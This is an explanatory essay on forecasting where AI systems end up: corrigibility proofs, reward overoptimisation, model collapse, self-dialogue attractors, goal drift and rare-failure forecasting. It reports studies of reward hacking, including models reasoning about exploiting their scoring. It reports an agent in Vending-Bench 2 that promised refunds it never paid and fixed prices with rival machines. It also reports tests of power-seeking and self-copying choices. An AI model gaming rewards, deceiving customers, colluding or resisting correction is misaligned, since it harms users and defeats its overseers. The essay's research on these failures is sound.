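One description of the danger is "unbounded atomic optimisation". Optimisation here means pushing the world towards certain states, and it is unbounded if nobody knows how hard the system can push. "Atomic" comes from computing, where an atomic operation appears to other processes as either not started or finished, never partly done. Optimisation is atomic if people can't in practice stop it before it is complete.

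A process that has no known limit, or that people can't correct along the way, is much easier to live with if it doesn't have both problems. Nobody can call back a firework after lighting it, but the amount of powder in it limits the damage. Economies have changed the world enormously, and nobody knows where the changes will end, but they have mostly come slowly enough for people to pass new laws along the way. The builders of medieval cathedrals similarly had decades to notice cracks and add supports.

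Competition, as well as speed, might prevent people from interrupting a system. A company may know how to switch off its trading agents but keep them running because it would otherwise lose customers to its competitors. If every company reasons this way, the agents together may be as hard to stop as a single very fast machine, even though each company can switch off its own. Predicting whether people will be able to correct the system then requires forecasting how institutions will behave, as well as how machines will.

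A system might also resist correction, as the realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues would if anyone tried to change its goal. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes an agent with five separate objectives, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing its task.

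The sizes of the weights enforce the order. If the task can earn at most 1 point and refusing to defer loses 10, no amount of success at the task can make disobedience worthwhile. In an ordinary weighted sum, a large enough task reward could outweigh safety. The order therefore requires a cap on the task reward, which also works against heavy-tailed errors.

Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a game where it can act, wait for a person's decision or switch itself off, and where neither the agent nor the person has all the information. Another theorem extends the result to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. It puts an upper limit on the probability that the agent violates any of the safety objectives, even with small errors in what the agent has learned about each objective and in its planning.

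These results answer the claim that corrigibility is impossible in principle for a capable agent. They don't establish that developers can train a system to have these objectives, which again raises the problem of finding out what goal a trained system has. The errors also have to stay small in situations unlike those in training. Nayebi shows that if an attacker can rewrite the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the rewritten agent will ever stop being corrigible, although people can check whether it stays corrigible over a limited period.

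### Preparing for surprises

Correction can also happen outside the AI system. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should aim for resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. Because experts disagree deeply about the future of AI, policies based on one forecast may do badly if another proves right. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that would help in many possible futures, such as better computer security, early detection of new diseases and careful monitoring of where organisations use AI.

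Suppose an attacker uses AI to write convincing emails that trick people into revealing their passwords. Defenders can limit the damage without predicting which model the attacker will use or what the emails will say. Spam filters, second login steps and good backups all help, whether a person or a machine wrote the emails. Several imperfect defences may work well together. If three defences each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all of them.

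That calculation assumes that the defences fail independently, which is doubtful. KataGo's different defences often failed against variations on one attack, and an intelligent adversary looks for the weakness that defences share. Resilience also requires enough people and institutions to survive the first failure and learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor think there will be time to adapt because they expect AI to change society over decades, mainly because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Someone who expects a capable system to act on its own within days would not accept that conclusion, even if he or she liked every policy on the list.

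People who rely on correction still have to predict that harm will become visible, that someone will act on it, and that the system will accept the change, all before the damage is permanent. Suppose an agent can spend at most $10,000 a day. If its accountant always notices misuse within seven days and the bank needs one more day to freeze the account, people can calculate that the agent can waste at most $80,000 without knowing its goal.

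However, the limit covers only money. An agent could spend $50 on something that does far more than $50 of harm, and it might also find a way to mislead the accountant or open a second account. Her employer can plant false invoices and time how long she takes to find them, so this forecast is much easier to test than one about the end state of the world. But the drill doesn't measure how well she would find mistakes hidden by someone who has seen how she works.

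## Experiments that let AI systems run on

Researchers can test forecasts about AI systems by letting a system run on in a setting where a bad result harms nobody. For example, they keep training a model long after its scores look good, train models on other models' output for many rounds, or leave two copies of a chatbot talking to each other. The end states they record are evidence of foresight only if someone predicted them beforehand.

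### Training against a learned reward

A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and its score is a proxy objective. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the real objective as a language model gets better at earning that score. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) replaced them, and its scores served as the real objective. It labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model to score highly on them.

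They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the true reward, set to 0 at the start. The results fitted two curves:

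best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. A larger α makes the initial rise faster, and a larger β makes the fall earlier and steeper.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward peaks at 1 when d = 2. This takes about 150 answers, since the KL divergence for best-of-n, d², is log n − (n − 1)/n. The true reward is back to 0 at d = 4, which takes about 24 million answers, even though the proxy score keeps rising throughout.

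Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This extrapolation was smaller than it sounds, because 60 times as many answers only raised d from about 2.4 to 3.2. They also found that α and β change smoothly with the size of the reward model, which lets developers estimate the peak for a size they have not tried. But they could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, the only score that developers can see in ordinary training.

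Gao and colleagues also found that, counterintuitively, a language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion, and the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both. But they warned against extrapolating too far, because neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Taken literally, both formulas let the true reward fall without limit. Whether the loss in a real system is bounded depends on conditions like those worked out by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and by Marklund and colleagues.

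*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from people's choices without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for the truth. The formula fitted well, but a parabola in d fitted about equally well. The two curves diverge at larger values of d, so the data were not enough to determine how fast the reward would eventually fall.

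Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of retraining the reward model along the way. If developers cover a distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the final reward should rise by βd log k. Going from one stage to two should therefore help as much as going from two to four. The researchers added that this could hold only up to some number of stages. In simulations for *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimisation shrank with each stage, but the improvements began to level off after three stages. One could foresee from the 2022 curves that retraining would help and that the benefit would have a limit, but not where that limit would lie.

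Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. They first derived from a simple mathematical model that the best attainable gain should grow roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. They then tested the formula with a reference model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, raising M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. (Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%.) If the gain is proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons increase it by only about 40%. The experiments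 selected among answers from an unchanged model, so they did not test whether the formula also holds when training changes the model.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, did change the model. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using GPT-4o mini to mark each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%, so developers using only the cheaper judge would have seen steady progress. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge dropped by more than 21 percentage points between its peak and step 600.

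Gao's curves would lead one to expect this rise and fall, but nobody had predicted the step at which the fall would begin. Yang and colleagues softened the fall by ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each step, which gives the model no fixed list to exploit. When they dropped about half the criteria, the average science score late in training was 57.4% instead of 50.4%, but it still fell by 16.4 points from its peak.

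A more accurate judge does not necessarily train a better model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer at once, and used both to train models to write stories. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight settings the judges that answered at once trained better writers, according to a reference model. One reasoning judge became a worse trainer as its accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.3%. However, the two kinds of judge had learned by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference, and there was no clear winner according to a second reference model. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best stage of training opened with the same line. These results suggest that a proxy's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is a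 poor guide to where optimising it will lead.

The most direct attempt at a forecast concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when a model learning to program would start to hack in at least half its attempts. For each programming problem, their simulator tracks only the probabilities that the model will solve it, hack it or do something else, and not the network's parameters. They used ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to fit how each batch of attempts shifts these probabilities, both for problems in the batch and for others. They then simulated the training of a 4-billion-parameter model under a training plan that was not used in the fitting.

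Over eight such plans, the median predicted step was off by 11.3% on average. Taking the median of five real training runs gave an error of 23.5%. The simulator also helped find an order of problems that let the model train for almost twice as long before hacking took over. The initial rate of hacking was not enough to predict the timing, because some models that hacked more at first took longer to reach the halfway mark. This is a good result, but the researchers knew the loopholes and could detect their use. They predicted when a familiar end state would arrive, which is easier than predicting an unfamiliar one.

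People may also get a warning during training. In the experiment described in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), sustained hacking began at about step 164. Reasoning about how to exploit the scoring appeared some 60 steps earlier, and signs that the model could assess the correctness of its own solutions more than 100 steps earlier. Among solutions that hacked, the share that the model's reasoning called correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, while the share it admitted were wrong rose from 11% to 74%. Anyone relying on correction instead of foresight needs such an interval and someone watching for the signs.

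### Training models on model output

Much of the text on the internet now comes from language models, and developers train new models on text from the internet. Researchers have repeated this loop many times to find out where it leads. They feared model collapse, a steady loss of quality until the models are useless.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two versions of the loop. In the first, each model learns only from its predecessor's output. In the second, each model learns from the original data together with everything that earlier models have produced. The difference is easiest to follow in linear regression, where a model learns a weight for each of p input features from T examples whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². After one round on real data, the expected error is

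C = σ²p / (T − p − 1).

If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of fresh error to what was there before, so the error after n rounds is Cn. If all data stay, the examples from round i make up only 1/i of the total when they arrive. Their noise therefore has a weight of 1/i, and its contribution to the squared error is C/i². The total is

C(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds Cπ²/6, or about 1.64C.

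Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an intermediate arrangement, in which each round discards all earlier data but generates more new data than the last. The contributions then shrink as 1/i instead of 1/i². The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of C.

| Rounds | New data replace old | New data only, in growing amounts | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
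| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

After 100 rounds, replacing the data leaves about 61 times as much error as keeping it. The error in the middle column grows slowly but without limit, so more data alone is not enough to bound it. For the last column, we can state in advance a bound that holds for any number of rounds, which is rare among the processes in this field.

The same team ran the loop with small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written these stories, so even the "real" data came from models. When each round's data replaced the earlier data, the error rose in every version they tried. By the eighth round, one model's output included the phrase "Grandma's possibilitant". When they kept all the data, the error stayed level or fell.

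The results for image models were less clear-cut. A model of human faces ended up producing a single face when its data were replaced each time. When all the data were kept, its error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. An earlier proof had predicted that error would grow if data were replaced. The π²/6 bound was offered to explain the new experiments, although the researchers point out that theory could have anticipated them.

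In a simpler example, we draw numbers from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them, draw equally many from the new curve, and repeat. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that the spread shrinks towards zero while the centre drifts randomly away from the true value. We can therefore predict that the process will end in a narrow spike, but not where the spike will be.

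Whether a loop has "collapsed" also depends on the definition, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph and saw no collapse, because the error had stopped rising and so was bounded.

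The same distinction explains most of the later disagreement. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that mixing real and synthetic data removes the damage only if the synthetic share shrinks to zero, and that the damage can be worse in larger models. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a finding that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, argues that keeping even 1% real data improves the outcome. These claims are compatible because the first two compare a model trained partly on synthetic data with one trained only on real data, while the thesis is about avoiding runaway decline.

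The bound also depends on assumptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of statistical models, keeping all data prevents collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases that don't meet the proof's assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast even though all data is kept. Nobody has shown whether the largest language models meet those assumptions.

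Schaeffer and colleagues think the worst scenarios are unlikely because developers add to their data instead of deleting it. They worry more about models forgetting rare kinds of data. If 1% of a model's training text is in a minority dialect and the model forgets the dialect completely, its average error may hardly change. A bound on the average error would still hold, but it wouldn't help the people who speak the dialect.

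### Models talking to themselves

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing tests of the new model. Anthropic's researchers had let two copies of the model talk to each other. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) says the copies received only minimal, open-ended instructions. In 90–100% of the conversations, they soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. Most then moved on to gratitude and spiritual themes. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Even in automated tests where the model had a specific task, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations reached this state within 50 turns.

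Anthropic had not trained the model to do this and described the result as unexpected. It would have been hard to predict from single answers. If each reply makes a theme 5% more prominent than it was in the message before, nobody would notice in one exchange, but after 30 replies the theme would be more than four times as prominent. A loop can turn a slight, steady tendency into an end state, just as long training turns a small flaw in a reward model into a large one.

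Later studies looked for attractors in other models. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on self-dialogues by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. A judge assigned each conversation to one of six phases, the last two of which counted as spiritual bliss. All four models reached the spiritual phases within the first half and stayed there. This evidence has two weaknesses. The phases came from earlier work on the same attractor, so they already included the state that researchers had described. The judge was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the study.

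In a second analysis in the same study, which did not use the judge, the researchers turned every message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and tracked each conversation through the resulting space. Whatever the random seed, conversations by the same model started in one region and ended in another. The end regions of different models overlapped only partly, so each model seems to tend toward its own region.

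*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) also reports that emotional tone changes differently across models. Grok 4.1's score for neutral language rose from 0.66 early in conversations to 0.79 late in them, and Nemotron's rose from 0.71 to 0.86. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.36 to 0.23, and Gemini Flash Lite's fell from 0.41 to 0.23. Someone who knew only about Claude's spiritual bliss could not have predicted that Grok and Nemotron would become more neutral.

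Instructions also affect the outcome. In the 2025 study of self-referential processing, models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families reliably described subjective experiences after being told to keep attending to their own processing. These descriptions were more alike across the families than their descriptions of other states. The experimenters chose a prompt that led towards the state they wanted to study, so the result is weaker evidence of where the models go when left alone.

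Researchers can now forecast how the next conversation between two copies of a model they have already watched will go. They do this by ordinary induction, which works because the experiment is easy to repeat. For a new model, they have no theory that predicts the attractor before the first run.

### Agents on long tasks

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal in its instructions. A conversation between copies has no such goal. Goal drift can happen without any change to the agent's weights or code, whereas a parent system judging its successor is concerned with changes to them.

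Rauno Arike and colleagues tested language-model agents for goal drift in *Technical Report* (2025). They gave the agents a goal in a simulated trading business, and exposed them to competing goals or first had them pursue another goal as a means to the main one. They measured drift by how far each agent's choices departed from its behaviour without these pressures. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every agent drifted to some extent. Agents drifted more over long periods in which they had to adapt, and when other parties put them under pressure.

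The researchers then varied the set-up to find the cause. Their evidence suggests that as the record of an agent's past actions grows, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the pattern in it, even when that no longer serves the goal. If so, the direction of drift is partly predictable, because an agent that has spent a long time on a side task will tend to continue it. A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), found that newer models drifted much less in the same simulation. But many of them continued drifting when started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, which tests run only from a clean start would not reveal.

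Vending-Bench, a simulation that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in 2025, puts an agent in charge of a vending machine. The agent has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee, which are all easy tasks, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. It starts with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, ended with about $2,200 on average, but its worst run ended with $476. Every model had runs that went wrong, often after a small mistake such as assuming that an order had already arrived. Some agents then got into long, irrelevant exchanges and rarely recovered. It would have been natural to predict that these breakdowns would happen when the model's memory of the conversation filled up, but the two did not coincide.

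The average did not predict single runs well, and the researchers could describe the breakdowns only after reading the records. The loss was still bounded, because the agent had only simulated money.

By early 2026, the breakdowns had become much less of a problem. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to make as much money as it could, ended a simulated year in the successor, Vending-Bench 2, with about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs, the company behind the simulation, reported that the model had promised customers refunds it never paid and agreed on prices with rival machines. The better agent was more likely to reach the end state its instructions described, but the false promises and price-fixing were new problems that arose from what those instructions left out.

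### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The failures on Vending-Bench are of two kinds. An agent that forgets an order fails in a different way each time, whereas an agent that cheats customers because cheating pays may do so in every run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure how much of models' error is of each kind. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

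error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much the results scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose two agents each have to pay a supplier $100. The first always pays $110, and the second pays $90 or $110 with equal probability. Every payment is off by $10, so the squared error is 100 for both agents. The first agent's error is all bias, which gives an error-incoherence of 0, while the second's is all variance, which gives 1. After 1,000 payments, the first agent has overpaid by $10,000, and the second's total is typically about $316 too high or too low.

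Only the first agent's errors add up to a definite end state. The arguments about convergent sub-goals assume an agent like this, which pushes the world in the same direction every time. If the errors of very capable systems are mostly variance, a forecaster should expect accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on programming tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. In all of them, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, which might explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but more incoherent.

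The effect of size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes of both kinds. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of small models. On the hardest questions, their errors were as incoherent as those of small models or more so, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of increasing size to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a curve. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, had suggested in 2023 that more intelligent systems behave less coherently. The results on reasoning length fit that suggestion well, but the results on size fit it only partly.

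In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and looked for a utility function that would account for the choices. In contrast to the research above, they found some evidence of predictability, since a single function fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. If models acquire coherent values as they get larger, people might be able to identify a system's goal and predict its end state from that, as Bostrom proposed in 1998.

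However, a forced choice produces a ranking even when the model has no real preference, since it may choose for a trivial reason such as the wording. Choosing between two sentences is also very different from working towards an outcome for months. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objection to utility functions that merely summarise behaviour applies here too.

The evidence for incoherence has limits too. Error-incoherence measures variance as a share of total error, so it can rise even when variance falls. If a model's squared bias falls from 80 to 5 and its variance from 20 to 5, its error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. On the tasks with right answers, the models were trying to give those answers, so many of the errors were probably lapses of ability. Such errors are weak evidence of how consistently a model would pursue a goal that differed from its developers' goal. The open-ended safety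 questions had no right answer from which to measure bias, so the researchers could report only how much the answers varied. A system with a fixed aim can still give varied answers, just as a strong chess program may play different moves in every game and win them all.

Both sets of findings may be right. A model could have fairly stable preferences when it answers one question and still act inconsistently over a thousand steps, as people do. Training can also shift the balance towards consistent errors, because reinforcement learning against a flawed reward pushes a model towards the same exploit on every attempt. Hägele and colleagues conclude that their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

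People can also remove the inconsistent part of a model's errors without meaning to. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts makes the remaining errors more consistent. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. A company that runs 101 independent copies and takes a majority vote will get the wrong answer about 98% of the time, so its errors will be more frequent but much easier to predict.

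## Forecasting AI behaviour from measurements, and the record so far

A company that has watched an agent work in one setting will often want to use it in another. Researchers could forecast the next conversation between two copies of a chatbot because nothing changed between conversations. When the setting changes, the agent's record is useful only to the extent that the new setting resembles the old one.

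### What an agent's past choices reveal

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new environment from its choices in an old one. The observer sees what the agent decides and what happens next, but cannot look inside it. The agent has a model of what causes what, and makes the decision that is best according to that model. Many different models could have produced the same record, so a forecast is certain only if it holds for all of them.

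An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative is better according to every model that fits the record. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision except one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

The paper's main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to get as many patients as possible to recover. In its training environment, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a particular level. All of them recover on A, and half recover on B. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level.

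Patients who reach the level only because of the drug may respond differently from those who have it naturally, who may be healthier in other ways. The observer therefore has to allow for any response from the other 60%. In the worst case for A, none of them recover on A and all recover on B, so A would cure 40% of all patients and B would cure 80%. In the worst case for B, they all recover on A and none recover on B, so A would cure everyone and B would cure only 20%.

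Bellot and his co-authors call the difference between the results that the AI expects from two decisions its preference gap. The guaranteed gap is −0.4 in favour of A and −0.8 in favour of B. Both numbers are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. The general formula for A is

guaranteed gap = P(level and recovery on A) + P(level and no recovery on B) − 1,

which here gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4.

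Now suppose that 90% of the patients in training had blood pressure at this level, that all of them recovered on A, and that only a fifth of them recovered on B. The two probabilities are then 0.9 and 0.72, and the gap is at least

0.9 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.62.

The response is unknown for only 10% of patients, too few to reverse the comparison. The observer can rule out B, and since there are only two treatments, the AI is strongly predictable.

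The forecast works in the altered example because the training environment already contained most of what the AI will meet in the new one. Records of its behaviour in several environments narrow the range further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that some part of its environment has changed, and not how, no record of its behaviour can rule out any decision.

Even the forecast of 0.62 depends on generous assumptions. The AI must be competent, meaning it has an accurate model of the training environment and knows what each treatment does there. It must also be optimal, always choosing the treatment it expects to work best. The observer must know which result the AI is trying to achieve, and must have seen what follows from every available decision. This last requirement is a problem for safety, because if one of those decisions is catastrophic, the observer must already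 have seen its consequences.

Some of these assumptions can be relaxed, though doing so can weaken the guarantees. If the AI's beliefs may differ from the truth by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the guaranteed gaps in the original example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI overlooks small differences between treatments, the forecast in the altered example still holds as long as it notices a difference of 0.62.

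Uncertainty about the goal weakens the forecast more. Suppose the AI has its own idea of health, which matches the doctors' measure for at least 90% of the patients who recover. If nobody knows how it regards those who do not recover, it might consider them all perfectly healthy. The guaranteed gap in the altered example then drops from 0.62 to 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, and the observer can no longer rule out B. If the AI also agrees with the doctors about at least 90% of the patients who do not recover, the gap is about 0.46 and the forecast still holds. Designers don't need to know an agent's goal exactly, as long as they know how it regards the outcomes they most want to avoid.

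### From small tests to millions of users

A test can also mislead because it is small. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public may send it billions. A failure that happens once in a million queries will probably not appear in the test but will appear many times in use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures before they happen. Instead of recording only whether a model's answer to a query is harmful, they estimate the probability p that it would be. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses may have a small chance of success. They then look at the highest values of p in the test and convert each into a score,

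score = −log(−log p).

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of records and rare events, suggests that the highest score should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by two-thirds. The most dangerous of 10,000 queries should therefore produce a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could anticipate the danger even though the model had passed every test so far.

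Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of test sizes, some with as few as 100 queries, 72% were that close. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest ones.

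They also forecast misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions casting the model as an assistant in various fields, such as sales or medicine, and gave it multiple-choice questions in which one answer would increase its power, keep it running or copy it elsewhere. They tried to predict how often the instructions would lead the model to choose such an answer, based on tests in which it never did. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the bell-curve method.

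A tenfold error may be acceptable to a developer deciding whether a failure is likely to happen once or thousands of times. But most of the misuse forecasts concerned the chance of one particular harmful sentence, not of any useful answer, and a multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools. The researchers also extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating a millionfold.

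The method also assumes that real queries come from the same source as the test queries. Attackers change their queries as they learn what works, just as the program that learned to beat KataGo changed its play. And developers have to name a behaviour before they can measure its probability, so the method cannot forecast a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

### Predicting ability from smaller models

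Developers have a more established way of forecasting how capable a model will be. A language model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computing power. They can therefore train several small models and use the results to estimate a large model's loss before training it. It is harder to predict from the loss how well the model will perform on tasks that people care about, such as answering questions correctly.

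In the best case, the score on a task follows a simple curve,

score = a × exp(c × loss) + b,

where a, b and c are constants that researchers estimate from small models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that this kind of curve fitted only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden breakthrough.

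A breakthrough can happen even when the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 70% per step it succeeds in 2.8% of attempts, and at 90% in 35%. Someone who looked only at completed tasks would see almost no progress and then a leap, even though measurements of single steps would show steady improvement. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* notes that a better choice of measure removes some breakthroughs but not all of them.

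The trend may also depend on details that look unimportant. On the reading test CoQA, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another, but measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text reversed the order. Of ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies, three showed clearly different trends between the studies. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other.

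The figure of 39% is not quite a success rate for forecasts, because a task with a sudden breakthrough may follow some other curve that researchers could learn to recognise. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may overcome the problem. Later work has found that keeping the training data the same helps. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss then corresponds closely to ability across models of different sizes and designs. Developers lose this advantage when they change the data between generations. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliably predicting task performance as a challenge.

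### How well people have forecast progress

People can also forecast by judgement, considering companies' plans and recent results as well as fitted curves. From June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on long-term risks. Some were experts in the relevant subjects and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

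Their forecasts of AI progress were too low. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that language models scored much higher than either group had expected on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The superforecasters underestimated progress more than the experts did. General forecasting skill was evidently not enough to foresee that the field was about to speed up, and the experts foresaw this only a little better.

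Forecasts over one year have been more accurate. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began surveying people on what the state of AI would be a year later, and 421 took part. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
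| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who consider technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

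The median forecast for FrontierMath was off by less than one point in a year when the best score rose twentyfold. But many forecasters were probably predicting only a rise from 24% to 40%, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score to 24% around the time of the survey. On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some participants expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking.

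The participants did worse on questions about AI's effects outside benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. They also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its own models, giving a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error of these forecasts, a standard measure, was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. These forecasts therefore give no evidence of skill, though three questions are far too few to judge it.

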